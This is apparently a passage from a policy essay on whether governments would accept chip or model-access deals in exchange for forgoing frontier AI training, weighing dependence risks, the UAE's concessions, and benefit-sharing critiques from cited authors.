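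The UAE's behaviour supports this argument. It accepted limits on its relations with China, a major trading partner, and promised to invest in the United States. No country is known to have changed its foreign policy to qualify for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The evidence is limited, though, because the UAE made these concessions to gain AI capability, while a country asked to renounce training would be giving some up. Chips may also become less scarce if China learns to make enough good ones to export.

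Dependence is the best reason to expect governments to be less willing to accept such an offer. A government that relied on foreign models for hospitals, companies and cyber defence could lose much more than its electricity supply if it were cut off, and rebuilding the ability to train models would take years. The loss of Mythos lasted less than three weeks, but governments considering an offer will remember that it affected close American allies.

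Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing schemes to increase the power of the United States and China unless poorer countries can set some of the terms. They point to health research, where those countries have supplied genetic material, usually without getting the promised benefits. They suggest that a large market such as India might have enough leverage to get better terms. If so, it would probably demand chips on its own soil and help in developing models, the rewards that add most to latent capability.

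Acceptance therefore probably depends on what the agreement requires. Many governments might accept inspections, customer checks or a break with Chinese suppliers in return for chips, since they would gain capability overall. Countries that could never afford a frontier model might also promise not to train one, but they would give up little and the promise would have little effect on risk. Mid-sized economies that could build a frontier model together would be the hardest to persuade, and Abecassis and colleagues are urging them to build one because they distrust foreign promises of access.
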